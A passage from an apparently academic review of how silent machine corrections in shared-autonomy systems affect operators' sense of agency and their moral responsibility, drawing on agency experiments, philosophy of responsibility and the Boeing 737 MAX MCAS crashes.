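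Participants noticed fewer deviations when the tilt made the target easier to reach. Fasola and colleagues acknowledge that people may have judged partly by the cursor's visible error rather than their own movement, which would help explain this. Either way, the result suggests that a helpful correction is harder to notice than an unhelpful one of the same size. In the cup-and-glass example, the controller turned the operator's push by 10 degrees. She might never find out if she wanted the cup, but if she wanted the glass, she would probably learn of the change from the hand heading for the wrong object, when she had less time left to resist.

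Virtual reality designers already rely on such failures to notice. Slowly rotating the virtual scene can make someone walk in a circle around a real room while she believes she is walking straight. Rothacher, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) report in *Visual capture of gait during redirected walking* that earlier estimates of the tightest unnoticed circle ranged from 5 to 22 metres in radius. They tested sixty people and found that those who relied more on vision to judge what was upright were worse at detecting the rotation. One operator may therefore notice a silent correction that another misses.

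### Prediction and success

The best-known explanation of the sense of agency is the comparator model. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also predicts what the person will see and feel, then compares the prediction with what she actually sees and feels. If the two match, the movement feels like her own. A small mismatch weakens the feeling, and a large one can remove it. This fits Nielsen's experiment, where the hand felt out of control once it curved away from the line.

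This kind of comparison mainly detects errors, and it is not obvious how finding no error produces a feeling of having acted. People also seem to infer their agency from other evidence. Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015), in *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, describe an experiment by Wegner and colleagues in which a participant stood still in front of a mirror while a helper behind her held out his arms where hers would have been and moved them. If she heard an instruction before each movement, she reported some control over the helper's hands. In a computer game devised by Metcalfe and Greene, players felt more in control when they did better, even if they knew that much of the improvement was not due to their own play.

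Synofzik and colleagues combined the two ideas by separating an immediate *feeling* of agency, which comes from prediction, from a later *judgement* of agency, which also draws on beliefs and circumstances. Moore and Fletcher proposed that people weight each cue by its reliability. On this view, a machine's changes should lower the sense of agency by creating mismatches but raise it by improving the results. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

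### Ratings and binding

Most researchers ask participants what they felt, typically by having them rate statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." Ratings are easy to understand, but wording affects them, some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and an operator can't fill in a form while steering. Ratings also measure the participant's judgement about control more than the immediate feeling of it.

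The main alternative to asking participants about agency is to measure *intentional binding*. In the original experiment, a participant pressed a key and heard a tone a quarter of a second later. She judged the keypress to have happened slightly later than it did and the tone slightly earlier, so the interval between them seemed shorter than it was. The interval did not seem shorter in this way when something else moved her finger. Researchers therefore treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

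Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures with thirteen people in a simplified flight simulator. Avoiding another aircraft involved choosing a new heading, entering it and pressing a button to engage it. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all three. The computer chose the heading at the second level, also entered it at the third, and also pressed the button at the highest. With each increase in automation, participants gave longer estimates of the time between engaging the command and seeing its result, and lower ratings of how far they had caused the manoeuvre.

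Participants pressed the same button at three of the four levels, but they felt less responsible for the manoeuvre when the computer had made the choices leading up to it. Asking operators to accept the computer's choices is therefore not enough to keep their sense of agency intact. A programmer who presses Tab to accept twenty lines of code is in much the same position as the participant who only pressed the button.

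The evidence from binding also has weaknesses. Automation did not significantly affect time estimates at the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds. At the highest level of automation, participants pressed nothing and judged the time from a green light and a sound instead, a slightly different task. Berberian and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.84 between time estimates and ratings, but they calculated each person's correlation from only four points. Since both measures changed steadily with automation, a strong correlation was almost certain. Binding also occurs, more weakly, when people watch someone else act, so it can't be a pure measure of one's own agency.

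### Three results that seem to conflict

Wen and colleagues tested whether people would feel in control if a computer ignored many of their commands but made them more successful. Seventeen students steered a moving dot into a square, using one key to turn it left and another to turn it right. In half the trials, the program ignored any command that would turn the dot away from the square, provided the dot was already heading roughly towards it. The students did not know about this assistance. The researchers had told them only that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of their control.

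The dot responded to commands after a delay of 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In the assisted trials, the computer ignored 31.5% of commands at the shortest delay, 43.5% at the middle one and 50.4% at the longest. Only one student noticed that the computer was ignoring many commands while the dot headed for the square. At the two longer delays, students rated their control higher with assistance than without it. At 100 milliseconds, the ratings were about the same. In a statistical model, better performance accounted for the whole effect of assistance on ratings.

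*Effect of External Force on Agency in Physical Human-Machine Interaction* (Endo, Fröhner and colleagues, 2020) seems to support this. Twenty-two people moved a handle to one of three targets. In some blocks of trials a motor briefly pushed the handle towards the correct target, with a peak force of 10 newtons. In others it pushed towards a wrong target or did not push at all. The cursor on the screen lagged behind the handle, and participants estimated the lag.

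| | Helpful push | No push | Wrong push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of own agency (0–1) | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Average underestimate of the lag (ms) | 78 | 56 | 47 |

Endo and colleagues report that participants felt stronger agency when the motor pushed helpfully than when it pushed in the wrong direction, although they contributed a smaller share of the force. Participants' ratings of agency were highest when the motor didn't push at all, whereas their time estimates indicated the strongest agency with the helpful push, so the two measures conflict on whether help is better than no help. Neither result is very secure. The difference in ratings between helpful and wrong pushes just missed statistical significance, and the type of push affected time estimates only in combination with the length of the lag. Participants' share of the effective force was also only slightly lower with the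 helpful push (77.4%) than with the wrong one (80.3%).

Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, found the opposite of Wen and colleagues. Twenty-four people used a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can, and the system blended their commands with its own. Participants first learned what the arbitration weight α meant and practised setting it with a dial. The researchers then removed the dial and hid the values. Participants did the task twice in a row, said which attempt had involved more assistance or whether the two were equal, and rated their sense of agency in the second.

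All four ratings fell as α rose from 0 to 1. Most of the fall came between 0.25 and 0.75, since the ratings did not differ significantly between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1. Participants also felt more agency in attempts where the arm took a longer, less efficient path (a correlation of 0.52). Even at α = 1, the machine chose only the arm's direction. Participants kept some control because the arm moved only while they used the joystick, and at the speed they set.

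More than half of the participants gave the right answer when two values of α were 0.2 apart. When the values were 0.1 apart, most said they were equal. This threshold can't be a fixed property of people, because the effect of α depends on how far apart the commands are. Suppose the operator pushes 30 degrees away from the robot's direction, and the two commands are equally strong. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.6 turns the arm by another 3 degrees, and raising it to 0.7 turns it by about 6. If she pushes straight at the can, she can't notice a change in α because it doesn't affect the arm's direction.

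### Why the results differ

The Munich ratings were highest without any push, so they don't contradict Collier and colleagues. The conflict is between Collier's result and Wen's. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews further studies on both sides.

What participants knew probably explains part of the difference. Wen's students didn't know a computer was helping them, so they had good reason to take credit for their success. Collier's participants were looking for the assistance, and had just compared two amounts of it when they rated their agency. But knowing about the help doesn't always remove the effect of success. Metcalfe and Greene's players knew they had been helped, and Collier and colleagues cite a study by Inoue and colleagues in which people attributed the improvement to themselves despite knowing about the assistance.

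Wen and colleagues explain their results by delay. When the dot responded late, students could not easily match each keypress to a turn, so they relied on whether they were doing well. This explanation is plausible and fits Moore and Fletcher's theory. But at 100 milliseconds, where the ratings did not rise, the assistance had not significantly improved performance either, so the students had no extra success to take credit for. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Delay also doesn't explain why ratings fell in Collier's experiment. When the delay was only 100 milliseconds, Wen's program ignored nearly a third of the commands, yet the students felt no less in control.

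The best explanation is probably the kind of correction. Wen's program was a limit that blocked some commands and added none, so the dot never turned in a direction the student had not chosen. When the program ignored a keypress, the dot kept going towards the square. Collier's system was a blend, so the person holding the joystick could see the arm move in a direction nobody had pushed. On the comparator model, that should reduce the feeling of agency much more than a missing turn.

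The Amazon system for picking items out of a tote supports this explanation. People felt about as much in control of it as of another design with a much smaller average α. The system took more control only as its estimate of the operator's goal became more certain, when its commands and the operator's were likely to agree. A high α may do little harm to the sense of agency if the machine is moving the arm where the operator is already pushing it. A proper test would compare a blend with a limit on the same task, match them for performance, and tell only half the participants about the assistance.

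Collier and colleagues propose measuring the disagreement directly, as the angle between the operator's command uₕ and the executed action u:

θ = arctan2(‖u × uₕ‖, u · uₕ)

In the cup-and-glass example, where the operator pushes at 15 degrees and the hand moves at 5, the angle between the two is 10 degrees. A controller can calculate this angle continuously, whereas operators can only fill in a questionnaire after the task. In their data, average angles were larger where agency ratings were low. They suggest that a system could monitor the angle and adjust its assistance to maintain the operator's sense of agency, though they expect the angle to capture only the immediate feeling of agency, not the considered judgement.

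The disagreement angle is a flawed test for substitution because, like any other measure of the size of a change, it does not depend on what the operator wanted. The angle is 10 degrees whether the operator wanted the cup or the glass. It also ignores changes in speed or force. Minimising the angle would make the machine follow the raw input, including the operator's mistakes.

People also don't always want as much agency as they can get. When Collier and colleagues gave participants the dial, only 4.7% of trials had no assistance, while 20.3% had an average α of about 1. In just over half, α stayed at or near 0.5. This may partly reflect inertia, because the dial started at 0.5 and in two-thirds of trials participants didn't move it after the attempt began.

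### Preserving the feeling by design

Some researchers try to help people without weakening their sense of agency. For *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) built a device that electrically stimulates people's muscles to help them catch a falling ruler. In *Demonstrating preemptive reaction* (2019), the same researchers report that people stimulated 160 milliseconds after the visual signal react 80 milliseconds faster than they would alone and still have a sense of agency.

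A batter using such a device might decide at the last moment not to swing. Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *myo action*, objecting that earlier devices force one outcome and override the user's intention. Their alternative detects a voluntary action from electrical activity in the muscles and then speeds it up.

Both devices may leave the batter feeling that she swung when she wants to swing, but only the one that responds to her muscles is designed to leave her arm still if she wants to hold back. This difference is crucial to the combined test, which counts an intervention as a correction rather than a substitution only if the executed action changes when she tries to do something else. She can't tell which device she has from how a successful swing feels, so she would have to change her mind and hold back to find out.

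The feeling is also weak evidence of authorship because designers can adjust it. If engineers shift the timing of a stimulus until users report a sense of agency, the reports are evidence that the adjustment worked, but little evidence of who moved the hand. Papers in this field often use "agency" for the feeling alone. In *Primed Action*, for example, Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025) present their work as assistance that does not "sacrifice agency". A device could preserve the feeling even when it is doubtful whether the user acted.

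Not feeling in control doesn't settle who acted, either. Nielsen's participants felt that they had lost control while they were moving their own hands. People also do many things with hardly any feeling of agency, such as shifting their weight when they reach for a cup, and nobody concludes that someone else did them. A sudden loss of the feeling of control is still a good reason to check the machine.

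There may still be practical reasons to preserve the operator's sense of control. Pagliari and colleagues point out that operators who disengage from a task are slow to detect failures and struggle to take back control. They accept that an illusion of control raises ethical questions, but argue that these should be weighed against the benefit of keeping the operator involved. One drawback is that operators may blame themselves for what the machine did. Fasola and colleagues mention experiments by White and Diedrichsen in which participants did not notice that the feedback had been manipulated and blamed their poor performance on a lack of ability.

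### Telling the operator what the machine thinks

If people can't reliably sense a correction, the machine can signal it. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, tested several ways of doing this with 25 people, who used a game controller to guide a robot arm under shared autonomy. They put bottles and condiments on shelves in one task and sorted rubbish from a cluttered table into recycling bins in the other.

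The simplest display drew a box around the object that the robot inferred the person wanted. A fuller version boxed every candidate and showed its probability. Of the two spoken versions, one named the inferred object whenever the robot's guess changed, and the other read out all object probabilities above 40%. In another condition, the robot helped without revealing its guess. The controller was the same throughout.

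All four signals increased the share of time that the robot's inferred goal matched the participant's assigned one. They also reduced corrective inputs, which Belsare and colleagues measured indirectly by counting how often the robot changed its guess during a trial. Since the software was identical, the improvement must have come from how people used the controls. Once they could see or hear a wrong guess, they could steer to correct it, much as Dragan's trained users learned to exaggerate their movements.

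Showing all the probabilities gave no consistent further benefit. The four signals did not differ significantly on either measure. Trust increased significantly only when participants sorted rubbish with the single box, from an average rating of 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7. Preferences depended on the task. For shelving, 52% preferred the display with all the probabilities and 24% preferred the single box. For the cluttered sorting task, 16% preferred the display with all the probabilities and 48% preferred the single box.

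The experiment did not measure the sense of agency, so it can't show whether signalling makes people feel more or less in control. It also tested only signals about the goal, not about the change to the input. A participant who saw a box around the cup knew that the robot was heading for the cup, but not that it had turned her push by 10 degrees. Knowing the goal is usually more useful for deciding whether to resist, because a wrong goal turns a small correction into a substitution. Someone reconstructing an accident would need to know both the goal and the change to the input.

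### When signalling does harm

Nobody preferred the spoken probabilities for shelving, and only 8% did for sorting. One participant called them "so distracting that I couldn't concentrate on the task at all". They nevertheless improved alignment about as much as the other signals, so the evidence of harm in this study is self-reported. The complaints still matter because participants could glance at a display when they wanted to, but speech went on whether or not they had attention to spare, and it was most frequent when the robot's estimates were changing.

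A signal is more likely to do harm when the operator is busy and it competes with something more urgent. In the last 300 feet of Flight 1549, ground-proximity alerts took priority over the low-speed warning. A voice announcing that the software was reducing the captain's pull would have competed with those warnings, and he could have done very little about it in the seconds that remained.

Signalling every correction also fails when the machine corrects constantly. A light that came on whenever a tremor filter changed the surgeon's movement would hardly ever go out, and she would soon ignore it. It could also draw her eyes away from the blood vessel. The European requirement to signal every intervention makes sense for lane-keeping systems because they intervene rarely enough for each signal to be informative.

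The machine should therefore choose which changes to signal based on what the operator could do with the information. It should signal a change in the inferred goal immediately, because she can still correct it. A simple box or a single word is probably enough. A filter could warn her only when it is blocking an unusually large or sustained movement, which may be deliberate. The machine can record the remaining changes without interrupting anyone. The record should contain the raw input as well as the executed action, since Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants could see the line on the screen but misjudged how their own hands had moved.

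## What responsibility requires of the operator

Suppose that after an accident an investigator compares the raw input with the executed action and finds that the machine changed what the operator did without telling her. She has an obvious defence: she didn't choose the change, know about it or have any chance to stop it. This relies on two conditions that most philosophers place on moral responsibility. Under the *control condition*, a person must have had enough control over what she did. Under the *knowledge condition*, she must have known what she was doing, or at least have been in a position to know. Aristotle already treated force and ignorance as excuses. In steps, the defence is:

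1. A person is responsible for something only if she meets the control and knowledge conditions for it.
2. A silent correction removes her control over the part of the action it changes, and her knowledge of that part.
3. So she is not responsible for that part.

Whether step 1 is true depends on what counts as control. One influential answer is John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of *guidance control*, which *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven 2018) adapts to machines. On this theory, the process that leads to an action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street needing help may be unable to go outside, so he lacks control even though nobody is holding him back. Step 1 is plausible on this account, as long as the knowledge condition doesn't demand actual knowledge. A surgeon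 who miscounts the swabs may well be to blame for leaving one inside the patient, even though she doesn't know it is there.

Step 2 is weaker, because people can lose knowledge without losing control. Most of Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants corrected a tilted line without knowing which way their own hands had gone. Similarly, a surgeon doesn't need to know which twitches a filter removed, as long as she knows where she is putting the stitch. Conversely, a driver may see from the lane-keeping light that the car is steering but be too late to resist. Step 2 therefore holds only if the change affects something that matters morally and the operator can't detect and counter it in time. Both conditions are met for the daydreaming driver whose car swerved into a motorcyclist, so the argument excuses her for the swerve.

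### What she did beforehand

The most common reply is that the operator accepted the machine before she used it. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits someone, but people blame him because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers use the term *tracing* for basing responsibility for a later act on an earlier choice. In another example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin. By the same reasoning, a surgeon who knows how a tremor filter works and switches it on is answerable if it blocks a quick movement she needed.

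Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice only works for results that the person could have foreseen. *The Trouble with Tracing* (Manuel Vargas, 2005) gives the example of Jeff, who decides as a teenager to become a jerk and years later, as a manager, cruelly dismisses some employees. The teenager could not have foreseen the dismissals, though it is natural to blame Jeff for them. Similarly, someone who hires a car with lane-keeping has in some sense accepted it, but she may not know that it could resist her when she makes room for a cyclist. If the maker never disclosed the function, she made no choice about it.

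Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a pilot has a duty to check beforehand whether his equipment will let him do what he ought to. If he skips the check and the equipment later prevents him from avoiding a collision, he can be responsible for it. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for most of what he knows about the aircraft, so designers have a matching duty to make the check possible. If they hide a function from him, responsibility for what it does moves back to them.

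Another reply is that the operator should have known. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes, unaware of the danger because he hadn't read the journal that reported it. Geneticists who use Excel are in a similar position, because researchers have been publishing warnings since 2004 that it converts gene names to dates. Excel does this silently, but the resulting "2-Sep" is visible on the screen.

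Gideon Rosen argues that ignorance is blameworthy only if it results from an earlier wrong that the person committed knowingly. On this view, a geneticist who never suspected Excel, and so never decided to skip a check, would be blameless. This seems too lenient, because it also excuses people who care so little about mistakes that checking never occurs to them. A more reasonable test is what a careful person in the same job would have found out. By that test, a geneticist had a good excuse for missing the problem in 2001 but a poor one in 2021.

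### What she would have done anyway

The operator also isn't responsible for a harm just because she would have caused it without the machine. Suppose the driver was about to swerve towards the motorcyclist when the car did it first. She isn't responsible for that swerve, because people are responsible for what they do, not for what they would have done. Similarly, a man who sets out to kill someone and finds him already dead is not a murderer, whatever his plans reveal about his character.

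Harry Frankfurt described the opposite case in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and can manipulate his brain to make him do it. Black will step in only if Jones shows signs of deciding against it. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided the action, yet he seems fully responsible, since Black played no part in it. Frankfurt concluded that responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise.

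A safety filter is in Black's position whenever the raw input satisfies its constraint, because it then passes the input through unchanged. For example, a driver passes close to a cyclist to frighten him. She doesn't know that her car has a filter she can't overpower, which would have stopped her from crossing the solid line to give him more room. She never tries to cross it, so the filter doesn't excuse her, and she is to blame for frightening him.

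The driver's case is easier than Jones's because Black would have stopped Jones from even deciding otherwise, whereas the filter would have acted only after the driver turned the wheel. She could still have tried to do otherwise, so even philosophers who reject Frankfurt's conclusion can blame her for not trying. Failures to act are harder to judge. Fischer and Ravizza imagine a man who ignores a drowning child, unaware that sharks would have stopped him from reaching her. Many people think he is responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save her. Similarly, the driver may be responsible for not trying to give the cyclist room, but not for the cyclist's lack of room.

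All this applies only to an idle machine. A system that continuously blends its own command into the operator's is in Black's position only when the two commands coincide. Investigators therefore need the machine's records to find out whether it was acting at the time.

### Meaningful human control

The term *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments wanted people to remain in control of the use of force and responsible for it. Few explained what such control required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions, based on Fischer and Ravizza's theory.

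*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if the reasons or the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a failure of tracking in software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. The software seemed accurate, but it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

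*Tracing*, in their sense, requires at least one person in the design or use of the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, tracing fails because no one meets both requirements.

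A lane-keeping system has trouble with tracking for much the same reason as the wolf detector. It responds to painted lines, but drivers stay in their lane mostly to avoid hitting anyone. Staying in the lane usually achieves this, but sometimes a driver has to cross a line to avoid a cyclist. Europe requires manufacturers to document how a system recognises deliberate manoeuvres, in an attempt to make it respond to the driver's reasons as well.

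Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, however, allow the relevant reasons to be those of designers or legislators rather than the operator's. A car that stops its driver from crossing a solid line may still be under meaningful human control, because it does what the legislature wanted. Their theory is designed to ensure that some human being is responsible, though not necessarily the driver.

Tracing can fail in a lane-keeping system as it does with the weapon. The engineers who wrote the software know the conditions in which it misreads the road, but they may regard collisions as the driver's responsibility, a view the UN regulation on driver assistance encourages. The driver accepts that she is responsible but may know little about what the system cannot detect. Training drivers would help, as would making clear to engineers that they are answerable for foreseeable errors.

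Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, add a rule from Flemisch and colleagues that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority to control the system, and that her authority should not exceed her ability to exercise it. They warn against scapegoating people when a system goes wrong, and point out that a driver who has lost track of the situation can do little with final authority.

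In Europe the driver has authority over lane-keeping, because regulations require manufacturers to let her overpower it. Her ability to do so depends on how much time she has. Suppose the system moves the car sideways at half a metre per second, and an unprepared driver takes a second to react. If the motorcyclist is 40 centimetres away, the car hits him before she can push back, and under the rule she is not responsible for the swerve. If he is three metres away, she has about six seconds to override the system, and she probably is responsible. The rule needs an exception for people who reduce their own ability, because a driver who is asleep is at fault for being unable to override the system.

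### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of this aircraft, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The fullest account of the software involved is the final report on the first crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they were likely to worsen the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the previous model that pilots would not need simulator training. It therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The stabilizer's angle sets the aircraft's trim, which is whether the nose tends to rise or fall when the pilot isn't pushing or pulling on the controls.

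MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, it turned the stabilizer to push the nose down. Boeing first limited each activation to 0.6 degrees, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. Since the stabilizer could move only 4.2 degrees in that direction, two uncorrected activations were enough to move it to the end of its travel.

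The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS would push the nose down unnecessarily. The most natural way to stop it was to pull back on the control column, which normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim. Boeing disabled that interruption while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. To stop it for good, they had to cut power to the trim motor with switches beside the thrust levers.

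Nobody had told the pilots about MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing proposed leaving it out of the flight manual and the list of differences from the previous model, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS ran in the background and that pilots already had a checklist for a runaway stabilizer, one that moves without a command. KNKT objects that a faulty MCAS activation doesn't look like a typical runaway, because the movement stops and starts and pilots can reverse it.

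Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds and trim the aircraft fully back each time. Its simulator tests covered a movement of 0.6 degrees but not 2.5 and did not include a false sensor reading. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one.

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar fitted a replacement left sensor to a Lion Air MAX. The sensor read 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it. On the next flight, the crew used the cutout switches to cut power to the trim motor after 3 minutes and 40 seconds, by which time MCAS had activated 12 times. They flew on to Jakarta and reported several faults, but did not report that they had used the switches or that the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, had run throughout the flight.

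A different crew flew the aircraft the next morning as Flight 610. The stick shaker started as they lifted off, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, the trim moved nose-down from 6.1 to 3.8 units in ten seconds. They extended the flaps again, then retracted them about three minutes later. Over the next five minutes or so, MCAS activated 21 times, and each time the crew trimmed the nose back up. Meanwhile, the first officer was looking for and reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed, and controllers kept giving the crew new headings.

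The captain then asked the first officer to take over, without telling him that he would need to keep trimming. The first officer used the trim switches only briefly. In less than a minute the trim went from 5.4 units to 0.3, and he was pulling on the column with 93 pounds (42 kilograms) of force. The recordings ended seconds later, and all 189 people on board died.

Like Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants, the captain had compensated for a change that he probably didn't understand. This kept the aircraft in the air, and for those minutes he had a good deal of control but very little knowledge. He couldn't easily explain to someone else what he was doing, so the first officer took over an aircraft that he could control only by continuing a correction nobody had described to him.

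### The second crash

On 6 November 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about nose-down trim caused by a false angle-of-attack reading. It directed pilots to the runaway stabilizer checklist and added that they could use electric trim to relieve the forces on the column before cutting off the trim.

*Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), reconstructs what happened on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Soon after take-off from Addis Ababa, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. After the flaps came up, MCAS moved the trim from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds. The captain trimmed up for two seconds, which recovered only 0.2 units. When MCAS activated again, he trimmed for nine seconds, and the stabilizer ended up at 2.3 units.

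The first officer then suggested cutting off the trim, and the captain agreed. This was 38 seconds after MCAS first activated, far sooner than the Lion Air crew that had found the same remedy without a bulletin. The third MCAS command had no effect, but the stabilizer was now stuck well nose-down and the engines were still near take-off power. As the aircraft accelerated past its speed limit of 340 knots, both pilots were pulling on their columns with an average force of 94 pounds. The first officer tried to turn the trim wheel by hand and said it wasn't working.

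After about two and a half minutes, the crew restored power to the trim motor and made two short nose-up inputs. Five seconds later MCAS activated for the fourth time. The aircraft dived into a field within half a minute, killing all 157 people on board.

### How the investigators divided the causes

KNKT lists nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, in chronological order and without ranking them. They begin with Boeing's wrong assumptions about pilots, its reliance on one sensor and the missing guidance on MCAS. Another is that the alert for disagreement between the sensors was not working on the aircraft. The remaining factors are the miscalibrated sensor, an installation test that failed to detect the fault, the previous crew's incomplete report, and the accident crew's difficulty managing the alarms and checklists and working together. KNKT states that it does not intend to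 assign blame, but its chairman, Soerjanto Tjahjono, said when he presented the findings that "everything points back to the manufacturer" and how MCAS was approved, The Phnom Penh Post reported.

Ethiopia's investigators named only MCAS and the false sensor data in their probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB (2022) then published its own comments because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out. French investigators also published separate comments, according to Flightradar24. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause, but argued that the crew's handling of the emergency and the airline's failure to prepare its pilots were also causes, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*.

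The flight data partly support the NTSB. The captain's first response restored less than a tenth of the trim that MCAS had removed, and a longer press at that point would have left the aircraft much easier to fly. But he had to work this out in under 40 seconds, with the column shaking and false speeds on his display. The crew knew more because of the bulletin, but they soon lost the physical ability to use that knowledge. A finding that better handling could have saved the aircraft doesn't settle whether the crew deserve blame.

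The table applies the two conditions to the people and organisations involved.

| | What they knew | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | How MCAS worked, its single sensor and its higher limit | Redesign it, add an alert, tell pilots |
| FAA | That MCAS existed; its flight control specialists may not have known about the higher limit | Demand changes or refuse approval |
| Crew of the flight before Lion Air 610 | That the trim was moving by itself and the switches stopped it | Stop the trim and report it in full |
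| Crew of Lion Air 610 | Nothing about MCAS | Counter it with the trim switches, or cut the power |
| Crew of Ethiopian 302 | The fault and the remedy, if their airline had prepared them | A good deal at first, very little once the aircraft was fast |

The parties at the top of the table had the most knowledge and control, months or years before the flights. The Lion Air 610 crew had enough physical control to survive, since the previous crew had done so, but they lacked the information they needed. Their excuse is therefore mainly ignorance, and that ignorance was not culpable, because they could not have learned about the function by studying manuals that left it out.

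### A gap or a crumple zone

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a new problem. Manufacturers and operators are normally responsible for what their machines do because they can predict and control it. A machine that changes its behaviour by learning may do something neither could have predicted. It would then be unjust to blame either of them, and we cannot blame the machine instead. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

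Johannes Himmelreich disputes the claim about control in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He argues that a commander who can decide whether to deploy an autonomous weapon has control over whether it inflicts harm, even if she doesn't choose each target. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He thinks that holding someone responsible includes several practices, such as demanding an explanation or a change in behaviour, and that these can adapt to new technology. His argument is convincing about these practices but less so about blame, because a victim's family who want to know who was at fault may not be satisfied by an explanation and a change to the software.

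Matthias's description doesn't fit the 737 MAX. MCAS followed a fixed rule and did not learn, so engineers could work out exactly what it would do with a false reading. KNKT says that Boeing should have foreseen such readings, since 737s had 25 stick shaker activations during or shortly after take-off in 17 years, most of them caused by failures of these sensors. Himmelreich's reasoning applies easily here, because the people who approved the design controlled whether it relied on one sensor, even though they were not in the cockpit.

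The case resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of the programmers and commanders. Boeing's engineers relied on pilots to deal with a malfunction, and the pilots relied on Boeing to tell them what could malfunction. Perhaps no single person at Boeing or the FAA understood both the full power of MCAS and how little the pilots knew. But ignorance within an organisation is an excuse only if its members had no duty to share what they knew, and Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees without updating the safety document that the FAA's specialists would have consulted. These gaps in knowledge make it hard to identify one culprit, but they don't mean that nobody was responsible.

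In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different danger from a gap in which nobody is responsible, because here someone is responsible but the wrong person is blamed. She argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. This protects the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

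The Lion Air first officer was an obvious candidate for a crumple zone, the person who takes the blame when a system fails. He was the last person at the controls, he was slow to find his checklist, and his training records mentioned similar weaknesses. Anyone who looked only at the final minute would see a pilot who failed to trim. Boeing's safety analysis had also put him in that position. KNKT points out that such analyses rely on the crew as a safeguard against failures but leave human error out of the probabilities. The design was acceptable on paper only because Boeing assumed that pilots would always respond correctly.

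Most of the blame eventually fell on Boeing, so the 737 MAX is not a pure example of a crumple zone. Investigators recovered the flight data and traced the fault to the design. Without those recordings, it would have been much harder to show that the crew had been undoing the machine's inputs for minutes. Elish's idea still fits the case better than Matthias's, because the risk was that the pilots would be blamed for too much, not that no one would be found responsible.

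It would be wrong to treat all criticism of a pilot as scapegoating, or to ignore the NTSB's points about the second crash. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, complained that the Ethiopian investigators had not explored why the crew failed to act effectively (AviationPros, *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*). The answer could matter for training even if it gives no reason to blame the crew.

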